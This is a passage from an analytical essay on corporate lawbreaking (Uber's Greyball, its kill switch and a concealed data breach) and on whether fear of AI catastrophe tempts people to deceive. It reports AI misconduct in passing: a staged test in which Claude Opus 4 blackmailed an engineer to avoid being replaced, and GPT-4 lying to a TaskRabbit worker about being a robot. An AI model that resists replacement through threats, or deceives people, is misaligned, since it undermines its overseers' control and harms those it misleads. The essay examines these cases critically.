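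The bureau also surveyed 60 agencies elsewhere, and 17 replied. Seven suspected that a ride-hailing company had blocked them, and four said they had evidence. The survey is a poor measure of how common the practice was, because an agency that Uber had fooled completely would have had nothing to report.

Portland decided not to penalize Uber, according to Engadget's *Portland finds Uber used 'Greyball' to evade 16 authorities* (2017). Federal prosecutors opened an inquiry, but it doesn't seem to have led to charges.

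### The Uber Files

In July 2022 the *Guardian*, ICIJ and other news organizations published stories based on a leak of Uber's internal records from 2013 to 2017. MacGann then revealed that he was the source. He had been a senior participant in what he exposed and had since fallen out with the company, so his own account needs some caution. The leaked messages are better evidence because people wrote them privately at the time.

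Uber proposed a global budget of $90 million for lobbying and related work in 2016. Its executives met with public officials more than 100 times between 2014 and 2016. One ally was Emmanuel Macron, then France's economy minister. MacGann wrote that Macron had shown a "clear desire" to work around French taxi law. Uber also paid friendly academics for favorable research.

When officials raided its offices, Uber used what staff called a kill switch, which disconnected the office computers from the company's servers so that investigators couldn't read the files. ICIJ found that Uber used it in France, the Netherlands, Belgium, Romania, Hungary and India. During a raid in Amsterdam, Kalanick wrote, "Please hit the kill switch ASAP." His spokeswoman said the system deleted nothing and Uber's legal and regulatory departments had approved its use.

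Uber executives privately admitted that the company was breaking the law. While Thailand and India were trying to shut the service down, Uber's head of communications wrote to a colleague, "We're just fucking illegal." Her message makes it harder to argue that Uber had merely found a gap in the law. It doesn't show that she thought Uber was wrong, since people can knowingly break a rule because they think it's a bad one.

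In January 2016, after taxi drivers' protests in Paris had turned violent, Kalanick messaged colleagues with the idea of a counter-demonstration. MacGann wrote that they would look at "effective civil disobedience" while keeping people safe. Kalanick answered that he thought it was worth it, because "violence guarantee[s] success". His spokeswoman denies that he ever suggested exploiting violence at the expense of drivers' safety. But drivers on the street were the most likely to get hurt, while Kalanick would share in the success. As with the detective, the cause is more likely to have been a pretext because somebody else bore the risk.

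### The breach that Uber hid

In 2014 a hacker found a login key in code that Uber had posted publicly, and used it to download data about tens of thousands of drivers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices how American companies protect consumers' data, began to investigate. In 2015 Uber hired Joseph Sullivan, a former computer crime prosecutor, as its chief security officer. He testified to the FTC about how Uber encrypted its data.

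In another breach, in October 2016, hackers found similar keys in Uber's private code and took the unencrypted names and license numbers of about 600,000 people. According to the appeals court opinion in *USA v. Sullivan* (McKeown, 2025), Sullivan and his staff tracked down the hackers and paid them $100,000 to delete the data and sign a confidentiality agreement. The agreement described the theft as research under Uber's "bug bounty" program, which rewards outsiders for reporting security flaws.

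Sullivan told Kalanick about the agreement but did not tell Uber's general counsel, though he assured other employees that he had. He also approved new statements to the FTC that the data was encrypted. When Dara Khosrowshahi replaced Kalanick in 2017, Sullivan told him about the hack but falsely said that nobody had downloaded anything. Khosrowshahi learned the truth, fired him and disclosed the breach.

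A jury convicted Sullivan in 2022 of obstructing the FTC's investigation and concealing a felony. Prosecutors asked for 15 months in prison, but the judge sentenced him to three years' probation. On appeal, he argued among other things that the confidentiality agreement had made the hackers' access lawful after the fact. McKeown and two other judges rejected that argument and upheld the conviction in March 2025. The full appeals court declined to rehear the case that November, and the U.S. Supreme Court's *Order List* (2026) shows that the justices declined to hear it in June 2026.

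Getting the hackers to delete the data may well have protected drivers, but Sullivan could have done that and still told the FTC about the breach. Hiding it protected Uber and his own testimony. His staff had noted that he "was just deposed on this specific topic" and that the news would look very bad. Like the founder who has already lied to her investors, he had more to lose if the truth came out because of his earlier statements.

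### Whether one kind of lawbreaking led to others

By 2017 Uber's troubles extended well beyond taxi regulation. At one point it faced five criminal investigations, according to *Corporate America's Second War With the Rule of Law*, an article by the Open Markets Institute, an advocacy group critical of corporate power.

The order of events fits the idea that tolerance for lawbreaking spread. Uber employees hid from taxi inspectors in 2014, cut investigators off from files in 2014 and 2015, and hid a breach from the FTC in 2016. They could excuse the first deception by saying that the inspectors were enforcing a bad law that protected taxi companies, but that excuse doesn't cover hiding the breach, because data security rules don't protect taxi companies. In the survey of employees described earlier, misconduct and moral disengagement each tended to lead to the other, which suggests how people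 could move from one deception to the next.

There are other explanations. Kalanick may have been willing to break almost any rule from the start, and Uber's fast growth gave him more rules to break. Investigators also find more wrongdoing at a company they are already looking into. And Sullivan came from outside Uber and had his own testimony to protect, so he might have hidden the breach even at a company that had never fought a taxi regulator.

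Lyft, Uber's main American rival, also entered cities without their consent. But it told Portland that it had never used anything like Greyball, and the Portland Bureau of Transportation knew of no evidence to the contrary. If that is right, defying taxi rules doesn't inevitably lead a company to deceive inspectors. Lyft is only one company, though, and Uber's deception stayed hidden for more than two years.

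An internal investigation in 2017 gives some support to the idea that wrongdoing spreads. Susan Fowler, a former Uber engineer, had written that the company repeatedly dismissed her complaints of sexual harassment. Uber hired former US attorney general Eric Holder and his law firm, who interviewed more than 200 people. A second firm reviewed 215 complaints about harassment, bullying and other misconduct, and Uber fired 20 employees. Kalanick resigned that June.

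Uber published Holder's recommendations but not his detailed findings. One recommendation was to drop company values that were redundant or had been used to justify poor behavior, including "principled confrontation." It is unclear which values belonged to which group, so we can't tell whether a slogan suited to fighting regulators had become an excuse for mistreating colleagues. The investigation was also about how Uber treated its staff, so it provides little evidence about why employees deceived officials.

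### The case for Uber

Passengers clearly gained. In 2016 the economist Steven Levitt and four colleagues estimated that Americans who used UberX, Uber's cheaper service, had received about $6.8 billion more in value in 2015 than they paid. The researchers based their estimate on the way Uber rounded its prices at busy times. Passengers in nearly identical conditions might see fares of either 1.2 or 1.3 times the normal rate, so comparing how many accepted each fare showed how much people were willing to pay.

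Two of the five researchers worked for Uber. The estimate also leaves out the losses of taxi drivers, some of whom had borrowed heavily to buy licenses. Uber lost more than $20 billion in a little over ten years, so its investors were paying for some of those cheap rides.

Scholars disagree about how to describe Uber's defiance of taxi regulation. Benjamin Edelman and Damien Geradin called it "spontaneous private deregulation". The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, replied in a comment that companies like Uber tend to appear where old rules badly need reform. *Corporate Nullification* (2015) is more critical and describes businesses that simply decide to flout the law.

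Breaking an unjust law to change it has a respectable history. In 1960 Black students in the American South sat at lunch counters reserved for white people and let the police arrest them. *Uncivil Obedience*, a law review article, reports that most accounts define civil disobedience as breaking the law openly and being willing to accept the punishment.

### Open and secret lawbreaking

Openness matters because it leaves the decision with other people. If a company runs unlicensed cars openly, the city can fine it, ban it or decide that the rule was silly, but hiding the cars from inspectors takes that choice away. Openness also makes the lawbreaker easier to punish, which discourages people who only want an excuse to break the law.

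| What Uber did | Open or secret | Did the law later allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ran cars without permits | Mostly open | Yes, in many cities |
| Blocked inspectors with Greyball | Secret | No, Portland banned it |
| Cut access to files during raids | Secret | No sign of it |
| Hid the 2016 breach | Secret | No |

The defense works best for the first row. Cities that examined what Uber did openly often chose to permit it. But Portland's temporary rules of April 2015 had already prohibited companies from blocking officials, almost two years before the public heard of Greyball.

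Even the launch in Portland was only partly open. Uber operated publicly but blocked inspectors from the first day, so they couldn't catch its drivers. Uber's record on accepting punishment is also mixed. A French court fined two of its managers in 2016, but by then the company had used the kill switch in Paris to keep evidence from investigators.

Secrecy is sometimes justified. Few would now blame the people who hid escaped slaves in the 1850s, because they were protecting people from terrible harm and had no lawful way to do so in time. Uber, by contrast, had millions of dollars for lobbying and many satisfied customers who could vote. In Portland it got permission about four months after it stopped operating illegally. An Uber supporter could fairly reply that the city might not have acted at all if the company hadn't launched first, but that would be a reason for launching openly, not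 for using Greyball.

### Companies that plan to change the law

Barry and Pollman call it "regulatory entrepreneurship" when a company enters a business where changing the law is a significant part of the plan. Their other examples include Airbnb, which needed cities to allow short-term rentals, and Tesla, which wanted to sell cars without franchised dealers. AI companies are in a somewhat similar position when they train models on copyrighted work while courts decide whether that is legal.

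Older companies mostly lobbied in private to protect businesses that were already legal, while newer ones often make the dispute as public as possible. In 2015, when New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, proposed a rule that Uber opposed, the company added a "de Blasio" button to its app that supposedly showed what service would be like under his plan. The button consistently predicted a 25-minute wait and led users to a petition. City hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days, and the mayor dropped the plan. The campaign was public, but it could still mislead people because the predicted wait never changed.

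Openness is also a weaker safeguard when a company grows quickly. Barry and Pollman describe companies that try to become "too big to ban" before regulators can respond. A city could have refused 50 cars, but by the time it can decide, it may not dare to remove a service that 100,000 voters use every week.

The strategy doesn't always succeed. *Institutional Entrepreneurship in the Platform Economy* describes Uber's failed attempt to change Dutch taxi law to allow UberPop, its service with unlicensed drivers. Companies that lose such fights early are easier to forget, so the famous examples make lawbreaking seem more likely to succeed than it is.

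Company law offers little protection against such bets. Pollman (2019), in *Corporate Disobedience*, writes that company law embodies the principle that corporations should seek legal change by lawful, democratic means. It lets people form corporations only for lawful purposes, and directors who knowingly break the law lose the protection that courts normally give to business decisions. But Pollman concludes that directors' legal duties to the company are not an effective way to police this conduct. One difficulty is that shareholders usually have to enforce those duties, and they have little reason to sue over lawbreaking that makes them money.

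## What the findings predict for people trying to avert AI catastrophe

Uber's managers could claim, at most, that breaking the law made travel cheaper and easier. Some researchers, campaigners, donors and staff at AI companies believe that AI could kill everyone, perhaps within years, and that their own work might prevent this. There seem to be no experiments on whether this belief leads people to break rules, so predictions have to be based on studies of police officers, charity workers and students.

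### Six features of the belief

| Feature | Closest finding | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Enormous stakes | People cheat more when others gain from it | Fairly good for small sums of money, none for lives |
| Short deadline | People who think the end is near support more extreme measures | Weak: one survey, about government measures |
| Strong moral conviction | People excuse lies that serve a cause they share | Fairly good for judging others, weak for their own conduct |
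| Close community | People lie more when their partners lie | Good in the laboratory |
| Secrecy | Detectives bend rules when nobody who disapproves can see | Fairly good, though it comes from interviews and case records |
| Slow feedback | People put more money into a failing project they started | Mixed: attempts to repeat it have had limited success |

The evidence on deadlines comes from a survey of 1,409 American adults, described in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026). People reported how soon they thought the world would end and what would cause it. Each then read about one kind of global risk, such as pandemics or unregulated technology. Those who thought the end was near rated the risk as more severe and were more supportive of extreme action, such as martial law or spending a massive share of the national budget. UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic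 beliefs are no longer fringe* reports the same pattern for people who thought humans would cause the end.

These are government measures rather than crimes, and the survey can't show that the belief caused the support. Puzzlingly, people who thought the end of the world would be good were more willing to support extreme action to prevent disasters, so the questions may partly have measured a general taste for drastic measures.

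Slow feedback could matter more than the experiments suggest. Staw's students saw five years of results and knew their division was failing. Someone who lies to get an AI law passed may never learn whether the law helped, because she can't see what would have happened without it. If no catastrophe follows, she can take that as proof that the lie worked.

An AI company has good reasons to keep some things secret, such as how to get its model to help design a weapon, so secrecy isn't a sign of guilt. But it still removes the check that seemed to matter most for the police.

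### Eight thousand expected lives

Suppose an AI safety researcher is thinking of leaking a forged document that would frighten a government into regulating AI. She puts the chance that this prevents human extinction at one in a million. There are about 8 billion people, so the expected number of lives saved is

0.000001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000

Almost no ordinary wrong outweighs 8,000 lives. By the same reasoning, someone trying to avert AI catastrophe should kill an innocent person if doing so would raise humanity's chance of survival by more than one in 8 billion.

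But the forgery could backfire. If a journalist exposed it, politicians might ignore a genuine warning later. Suppose the chance that it brings about extinction in some such way is 1.5 in a million. Then the sum becomes

(0.000001 − 0.0000015) × 8,000,000,000 = −4,000

The forgery now leads to an expected loss of 4,000 lives. Whether it saves or loses lives depends on a difference of half a chance in a million, and nobody can estimate the effects of a forged document that precisely. Counting future generations doesn't help, because it changes the size of the result but not its sign. With 8 trillion people at stake, the expected loss is 4 million lives.

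Enormous stakes make it more important to be right about whether the forgery would help, but they don make it more likely to help. If the researcher has no idea whether it is more likely to help or to backfire, the two chances roughly cancel out, and she is left with the ordinary harm of deceiving a government. An honest report might backfire too, but unlike the forgery, it isn't certain to do harm, and other people can read it and point out her mistakes.

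In practice she may do only the first sum. Like the founder with the vaccine refrigerator, she chooses her own estimates, and she has probably spent much longer imagining how the forgery could succeed than how it could fail.

Even people with no such bias will act too often if each decides alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show this for groups in which everyone is purely altruistic and any one member can act. Suppose 20 researchers independently consider the forgery, which would in fact do more harm than good, and each has a 10% chance of misjudging it. The chance that at least one goes ahead is

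1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

or 88%, compared with 10% if only one person had the opportunity. The person who acts is the one who made the mistake.

Bostrom and his colleagues conclude that people in this position should be more willing to conform to what others think. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that, as they admit, the historical record doesn't clearly support this principle. The people who hid escaped slaves acted without society's consent, and they were right. The objection is a good reason not to forbid all independent action, but it doesn't help the researcher tell whether her own case is an exception.

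### Do the ends justify the means?

Critics say that this way of thinking breeds harmful acts. Many of them focus on effective altruism because the movement has put a lot of money and people into reducing the risk from AI. Carleton University's *What can the philanthropic sector take from the downfall of Samuel Bankman-Fried* quotes the writer David Z. Morris, who called the movement's ethos "little more than a fancy way of saying 'the ends justify the means'". Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls effective altruism a dangerous cult and cites Bankman-Fried as the most obvious example of the harm it has done. Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology* similarly argues that the ideology of people who think AI will end civilization has "no logical ceiling on justified action".

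In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) raises a different worry from within AI safety, that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to fill the cosmos with blissful AIs. If so, belief in a good cause could help bring about the catastrophe that other believers are trying to avert.

Some evidence supports the critics' view of effective altruists' attitudes. *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2025) compared 119 effective altruists with 176 people from the general population and 65 people who had donated an organ to a stranger. The effective altruists were more willing to accept harming a few people to benefit many, although the movement's founding texts reject this. They scored 0.96 standard deviations above the general population, so a random effective altruist has about a 75% chance of scoring higher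 than a random member of the public. They scored 1.18 standard deviations above the organ donors, so making a large sacrifice for strangers doesn't require this attitude.

That is a large difference, but Law and colleagues had not predicted it and made the comparison as an exploratory check. The questionnaire also asks people whether they agree with abstract statements, such as that innocent people must sometimes die as collateral damage if more are saved overall. Many people who support their country in a war would agree with that, but few of them would commit fraud.

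The philosopher Peter Singer, whose work helped to inspire effective altruism, accepted part of the critics' charge. In Common Dreams' *Has FTX Debacle Discredited Effective Altruism* (2022), he argued that the end sometimes does justify the means, as when people lied to the Gestapo about Jews they were hiding. He also cited Booker T. Washington, who let white donors believe that his college for Black students taught only trades, farming and domestic service, because they would not have paid for Black students to study philosophy. Singer thought this deception was justified, but that Bankman-Fried's alleged deception was "unnecessary and unjustified" and put at risk the causes Bankman-Fried wanted to help.

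Washington's case is uncomfortably close to that of the charity manager who inflated her vaccination figures. Both deceived donors who might have refused to pay if they had known the truth. Singer would presumably say the difference is that Washington had no honest way to provide the education. The lack of an honest alternative is one of Klockars's conditions for a Dirty Harry problem, but it is harder for the person who needs the money to judge whether one exists than for a philosopher a century later.

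Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity, addressed this difficulty years before FTX existed. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, suggested that people evolved to seize power in the sincere belief that they are helping the group, and then to use it for themselves. He compared the human mind to "corrupted hardware". Someone who knows she has this flaw should give little weight to her feeling that cheating would be best for everyone.

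Yudkowsky proposed following rules against cheating and murder even when breaking them really would help. An exception for such cases would defeat the rules, because people would insist that theirs was one. He still judged the rules by their results, and thought that humans do better by obeying them than by trusting their own judgment about exceptions.

The argument is most convincing for acts that bring the wrongdoer money or power. It is weaker for someone who expects to go to prison for what she does, though she might still want her friends' admiration.

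Leading effective altruists took a similar position when FTX collapsed. MacAskill (2022) wrote in *A personal statement on FTX* that effective altruists should strongly oppose "ends justify the means" reasoning, and that anyone who thinks they are the exception is fooling themselves. He cited passages from his own book and from Toby Ord's *The Precipice* to show that the movement had said so before. This needn't contradict Singer, because even if some lies are justified, people who go looking for justified lies may do more harm than people who don't.

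In *We must be very clear*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger (2022) called himself about as hardcore a utilitarian as it is possible to be, but still thought fraud for the cause was basically unacceptable. He argued on utilitarian grounds that people deceive themselves about their motives, that those who act alone are prone to the unilateralist's curse, and that it is very useful to be someone others can trust never to commit fraud.

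One reader asked whether being trusted was worth more than a few billion dollars. Large enough stakes could override any rule justified by its results, and few stakes are larger than human extinction. Hubinger's point about self-deception is less vulnerable to this objection, because if the researcher has misjudged whether her forgery will help, higher stakes make her mistake worse.

### Reasons to expect good conduct

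Some features of these groups should make wrongdoing less likely. One is moral consistency, though the evidence for it is thin. Most attempts to replicate the moral licensing experiments found no effect in either direction. In the audit by Donnelly and colleagues, five findings showed consistency and two showed licensing, but none of the five was about honesty. Someone who took a pay cut to work on AI safety might be more honest than average, but as with the detective, it matters whether she values honesty itself or cares only about the result.

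Explicit rules could help with that. *You can't trust violence*, an essay by an advocate of reducing AI risk, reports that the protest group Stop AI had a policy of nonviolence from the start and counted property damage as violence. Pause AI, another campaign group, rejects all illegal activity.

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) argues that unlawful violence couldn't save anyone, because other companies and countries would keep building AI. He thinks only an international ban enforced by states could work. He compares violence to killing puppies to cure a child's cancer, which doesn't work however desperate the parent is.

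Yudkowsky's newer argument is a weaker safeguard than his 2008 rule because it depends on a forecast, while the rule applied even when breaking it would help. One reader pointed out that an attacker might believe that removing one executive would gain time. Someone who believes that could accept the rest of the argument and still see a reason to attack.

People who warn about AI also depend on public trust. They are asking governments to act on a danger that most voters can't assess, so being caught in a lie could hurt them more than it would hurt an ordinary company. *You can’t trust violence* argues similarly that terrorism would discredit the movement and give governments an excuse to crack down on dissent. But the fear of losing trust deters only people who expect to be caught. It might even lead a group to hide a member's misconduct.

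Several readers pointed out to Hubinger that condemning fraud takes no sacrifice, and a person planning a fraud would condemn it too. Giving up money is better evidence of sincerity. In 2023 the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, returned a $1.25 million grant from FTX's foundation to the bankruptcy estate. It had spent little of the grant and had other donors, so returning the money was easier for it than it would have been for many grant recipients.

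### Five predictions

The evidence suggests the following predictions, some of which are reassuring.

1. **Errors in warnings about AI will lean toward the cause.** People excuse lies that serve a goal they share, so they will probably be slow to correct exaggeration by their own side. This prediction fails if published warnings understate the evidence about as often as they overstate it, or if AI risk writers correct their allies as quickly as their opponents.

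2. **AI companies founded on safety will weaken their promises mainly when keeping them would mean falling behind competitors, and will cite the mission as the reason.** Theranos launched its tests under similar pressure. Several promises kept at great expense would count against this. If companies with no safety mission weaken similar promises just as often, competition explains the behavior better than belief does.

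3. **Violence will remain very rare, and established groups won't organize it.** Millions of people have strong moral convictions and never hurt anyone, and these groups have both rules and practical reasons against violence. The prediction fails if an established group plans or endorses an attack, or if several attackers turn out to be members in good standing.

4. **Serious misconduct will be more common where outsiders can't look.** Counting known cases is a poor test, because a closed organization can hide its misconduct. Investigators would have to examine open and closed organizations equally thoroughly, and finding no more wrongdoing in the closed ones would count against the prediction.

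5. **People who work on AI risk won't cheat more than similar professionals in matters unrelated to the cause, such as expense claims.** Moral licensing implies that they will, but the evidence for it is weak. If auditors found clearly more padded expenses at AI safety organizations than at comparable employers, this prediction would be wrong and licensing would deserve another look.

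## Exaggeration and honesty in warnings about AI

If people who fear AI excuse each other's overstatements, their warnings should overstate the danger more often than they understate it. Many critics say they do. But some people who want to stop AI development complain that their allies make the danger sound smaller than they think it is. Decades earlier, climate scientists also faced temptations both to overstate and to understate danger.

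### Schneider's double bind

In 1989 the climate scientist Stephen Schneider told *Discover* magazine that reducing the risk of disastrous climate change would require public support, and therefore media coverage. "So we have to offer up scary scenarios, make simplified, dramatic statements," he said, and make little mention of doubts. He said each scientist had to decide on the right balance between being effective and being honest.

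Critics have treated this as a confession. Schneider replied in 1996, after the economist Julian Simon had falsely quoted him as saying that scientists should consider stretching the truth. Simon admitted that mistake but kept using a shortened version of the real quotation. Critics usually cut the phrase "double ethical bind", Schneider's name for the conflict, and his last line, in which he hoped the right balance "means being both". The Economist's version, which *sorry stephen* (Loder, 2010) reproduces, also dropped his opening statement that scientists are bound to tell the whole truth, including all the caveats.

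The full quotation reflects much better on him than the short one, but it doesn't entirely clear him, because talk of a balance implies that a scientist may give up some honesty. His later advice was stricter. He recommended metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, backed by longer articles and books for readers who want details. He also urged scientists who offer probabilities to say which ones are subjective and what they are based on.

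### Four ways to mislead

People can mislead an audience about AI by saying something false, leaving out caveats, choosing the most alarming true example, or hiding their real view to seem moderate.

In May 2023 Tucker Hamilton, a US Air Force colonel, told a London conference about a simulated test in which an AI-controlled drone killed its operator for getting in its way. News outlets around the world repeated the story. Hamilton then said he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment that the Air Force had never run. His original account was false, but he may not have intended to deceive anyone.

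Headlines often omit a speaker's caveats. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He also said that current models pose little risk, and that he was worried about a superintelligence that might emerge once AI systems start improving themselves. A Chinese news brief, TMTPost's *Anthropic研究员称AI未来十年“灭绝人类”概率超10%*, included that caveat in its text but not its headline. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* also left it out of their headlines.

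A campaigner could mislead people by citing an alarming but true result from Anthropic's 2025 test of its model Claude Opus 4 without explaining how the test was designed. The model played an assistant at an invented company, where emails revealed that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer in charge was having an affair. In one version, the model threatened to expose the affair in 84% of runs. Anthropic explained that it had designed the scenario to leave the model only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. Given more options, the model preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision makers.

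Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic the day before many of those headlines appeared. In a post quoted in *Yes They Want to Kill Us* (Solnit, 2026), he wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear privately.

### Bioweapons and staged tests

One disputed claim is that AI models with downloadable weights, which anyone can strip of safeguards, help people make biological weapons. For *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* (2023), Gopal and colleagues asked people at a hackathon to find out how to obtain the 1918 flu virus. A modified version of Meta's Llama 2 gave some of them nearly all the key information. But the exercise had no comparison group using only a search engine, so it couldn't show that the model had helped. The pseudonymous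 writer 1a3orn made this objection the same year in *Propaganda or Science*, which accused policy papers of citing such work as proof of more than it showed.

Trials with a comparison group then found little benefit from using a language model. RAND reported in 2024 that teams planning a mock biological attack did no better with a language model than with the internet alone. OpenAI ran a trial with 50 biology experts and 50 students, in which half of each group could use GPT-4. Access to GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 among the experts and 0.25 among the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. The trial could have missed a smaller effect, though, because with only 25 people in each comparison group, an effect had to be about 0.8 standard deviations for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

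Advocates can reply that they were warning about future models, as the title of the hackathon paper indicates, and later evidence supports them. In a 2025 trial by Anthropic, people using Claude Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high on plans for acquiring a biological weapon as people with only the internet. It was reasonable to tell a legislator in 2023 that future models might be dangerous, but it was an exaggeration to say that researchers had shown existing open models to be dangerous.

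The other common complaint is that people describe staged tests as if the model had acted spontaneously. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had persuaded a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA. When the worker asked if it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment. A researcher had operated the browser for GPT-4 and prompted it along the way, but in many retellings it did all this by itself. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) compares research on scheming by AI models to the attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language, when researchers read too much into striking anecdotes.

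The people who run these tests answer that they have to stage them, because waiting for a model to blackmail a real person would be reckless. That is a good defense of the tests, but it doesn't excuse a campaigner who describes the blackmail without saying it was staged. Anthropic said it knew of no such blackmail outside the tests.

Some critics blame the press and the industry more than they blame campaigners. Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, accuses reporters of telling the public that software had gained human-level awareness and was about to kill everyone, which neither Coxon nor Hubinger had said.

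### The charge of understatement

In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour (2023) accused much of the AI safety community of hiding how worried it was. They had met many people who thought that all progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking, should ideally stop. These people thought a stop wasn't feasible and expected to lose influence if they called for one, so they advocated something milder and chose their words tactically, while avoiding outright lies.

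Leahy and Alfour's main example was responsible scaling policies, in which companies promise to add safeguards as their models become more capable. People who privately wanted a halt praised these policies in public. Politicians then heard that there was an acceptable way to continue, and that only a fringe wanted a halt. If Leahy and Alfour are right, this tactical moderation made a halt even less feasible.

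One reader objected that hiding a belief isn't what most people mean by lying, and that supporting a second-best policy isn't dishonest. Someone who wants a $20 minimum wage, for example, can campaign for $15. The reader acknowledged that she must still admit to wanting $20 when she discusses what she thinks is best, and with that condition the comparison is fair. A follow-up post, *on lies and liars*, complained that other readers had insisted that lies of omission aren't lies.

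The evidence for this charge is mostly private conversations that nobody else can check. Leahy and Alfour also singled out the researcher Paul Christiano, a prominent supporter of the milder policy, for the "loudest silence". But that same month Christiano stated his preference openly, writing in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that a lasting, well-enforced global pause would reduce the risk significantly further if the world were united behind it.

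Understatement of this kind complicates the prediction that errors will lean toward alarm. People who exaggerate and people who play down their fears may both be trying to prevent a catastrophe, and may disagree only about what will persuade a politician. A better prediction is that errors will lean toward whatever the speaker thinks will help. There is also some evidence against the prediction that allies will be slow to correct each other. 1a3orn published his criticism on LessWrong, where many readers take extinction risk seriously. On the Effective Altruism Forum, the comment objecting to Leahy and Alfour's use of "lying" was by far the most popular reply, according to another reader.

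### Greater than 10%

Coxon's resignation posts show how the same words can seem candid to some people and alarmist to others. He wrote on September 8, 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", and that people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His first post had more than 100 million views within two days (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). Hubinger, who had condemned fraud for a good cause after FTX collapsed, replied that Coxon was correct and gave his own estimate. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence, that is, making sure it does what people intend.

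Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, treats this as honesty from the person responsible for the work. If Hubinger believed it but had given a bland answer, he would have been doing what Leahy and Alfour complained about. In 2023 they imagined safety staff at AI companies saying publicly that there was more than a 10% chance of everyone dying unless progress stopped. Hubinger gave the same number, though he didn't call for a halt.

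In *The contagion of fear*, Cantrill (2026) thinks the statements were irresponsible. He argues that experts should be most careful when they raise an alarm, because the public has to trust them. Coxon mentioned attacks on infrastructure and extinction-level bioweapons without explaining how either would kill everyone, and he is an expert in neither. Cantrill also points out that frightened experts may have become afraid because other experts were, in which case their number is weak evidence that the fear is justified.

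In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) objects to giving a number at all, because people who hear "10%" from a senior researcher assume that it comes from data or a model, when it is a personal judgment. Hubinger met half of Schneider's standard: he said the estimate was personal, but his post didn't give a basis for it. Gold would have him warn people without a number, but then one listener may take "a serious risk" to mean 1% and another 50%, and neither would know what Hubinger thinks.

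Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepts the posts as good evidence of what people at these companies believe, but not as evidence that AI will kill everyone. This useful distinction also applies when other insiders agree. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, reports that the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable", which endorses the estimate without giving an argument for it.

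The posts may have changed some minds, but the evidence is poor. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) cites a poll in which 64% of respondents thought advanced AI was likely to eventually threaten humanity's survival. The result followed what one journalist called a year's worth of change in a week. The poll is dated September 9, the day after Coxon resigned, so most of the change probably had other causes. Critics have also accused the pollster of asking leading questions about AI.

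### What exaggeration does to trust

There don't seem to be any studies of how people react when they learn that a warning about AI was exaggerated. The closest research is on caveats and false alarms.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people. Giving a numerical range around a figure, such as the unemployment rate, reduced trust only slightly. If that holds for AI, Schneider's bind is less severe than he thought, because scientists can include their doubts without losing much trust. But people may react differently when the uncertainty is about whether AI will kill everyone.

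In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), LeClerc and Joslyn had people use forecasts to decide whether to salt roads. Many false alarms made people less willing to follow the advice, while stating the probability of freezing improved their decisions. This is a reason to include probabilities in warnings, at least when forecasters have a record to base them on. People would presumably react worse to deliberate exaggeration than to false alarms, which are honest mistakes.

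People also sometimes keep believing a falsehood after it is exposed. As a student, Cantrill falsely told a packed computer lab that a virus was spreading through its machines. People panicked and lost their work. When he and his friends admitted it was a prank, some people in the lab didn't believe them.

### Rules for honest advocacy

Leahy and Alfour proposed a norm of publicly stating one's true beliefs about grave matters. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, took a similar approach in 2024, when it stated bluntly in its communications strategy that it wanted to convince major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI. *Let the lie come into the world, even dominate the world* argues against lying even to strangers, partly because lying is a poor strategy.

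Yudkowsky's own rule, in *Meta-Honesty* (2018), is not to lie where a normal, highly honest person wouldn't, and to be honest about the circumstances in which one would lie. *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful* replies that people who never say anything false can still mislead by choosing which truths to tell. This is a serious weakness in any rule that covers only false statements. Of the examples above, such a rule would have forbidden the drone story but not the 84% figure, the missing caveats or the tactical silence.

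A stricter test is whether listeners would feel misled if they learned everything the speaker knew. To pass it, someone describing the blackmail experiment would have to add a sentence saying that Anthropic had left the model only two options.

### Sincere and strategic fear

In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) argues that extinction warnings can advertise the technology's power. In *Red Lines*, Wallens (2026) asks why AI companies don't shut their systems down if extinction is imminent. The usual answer is that they expect less careful rivals to carry on without them.

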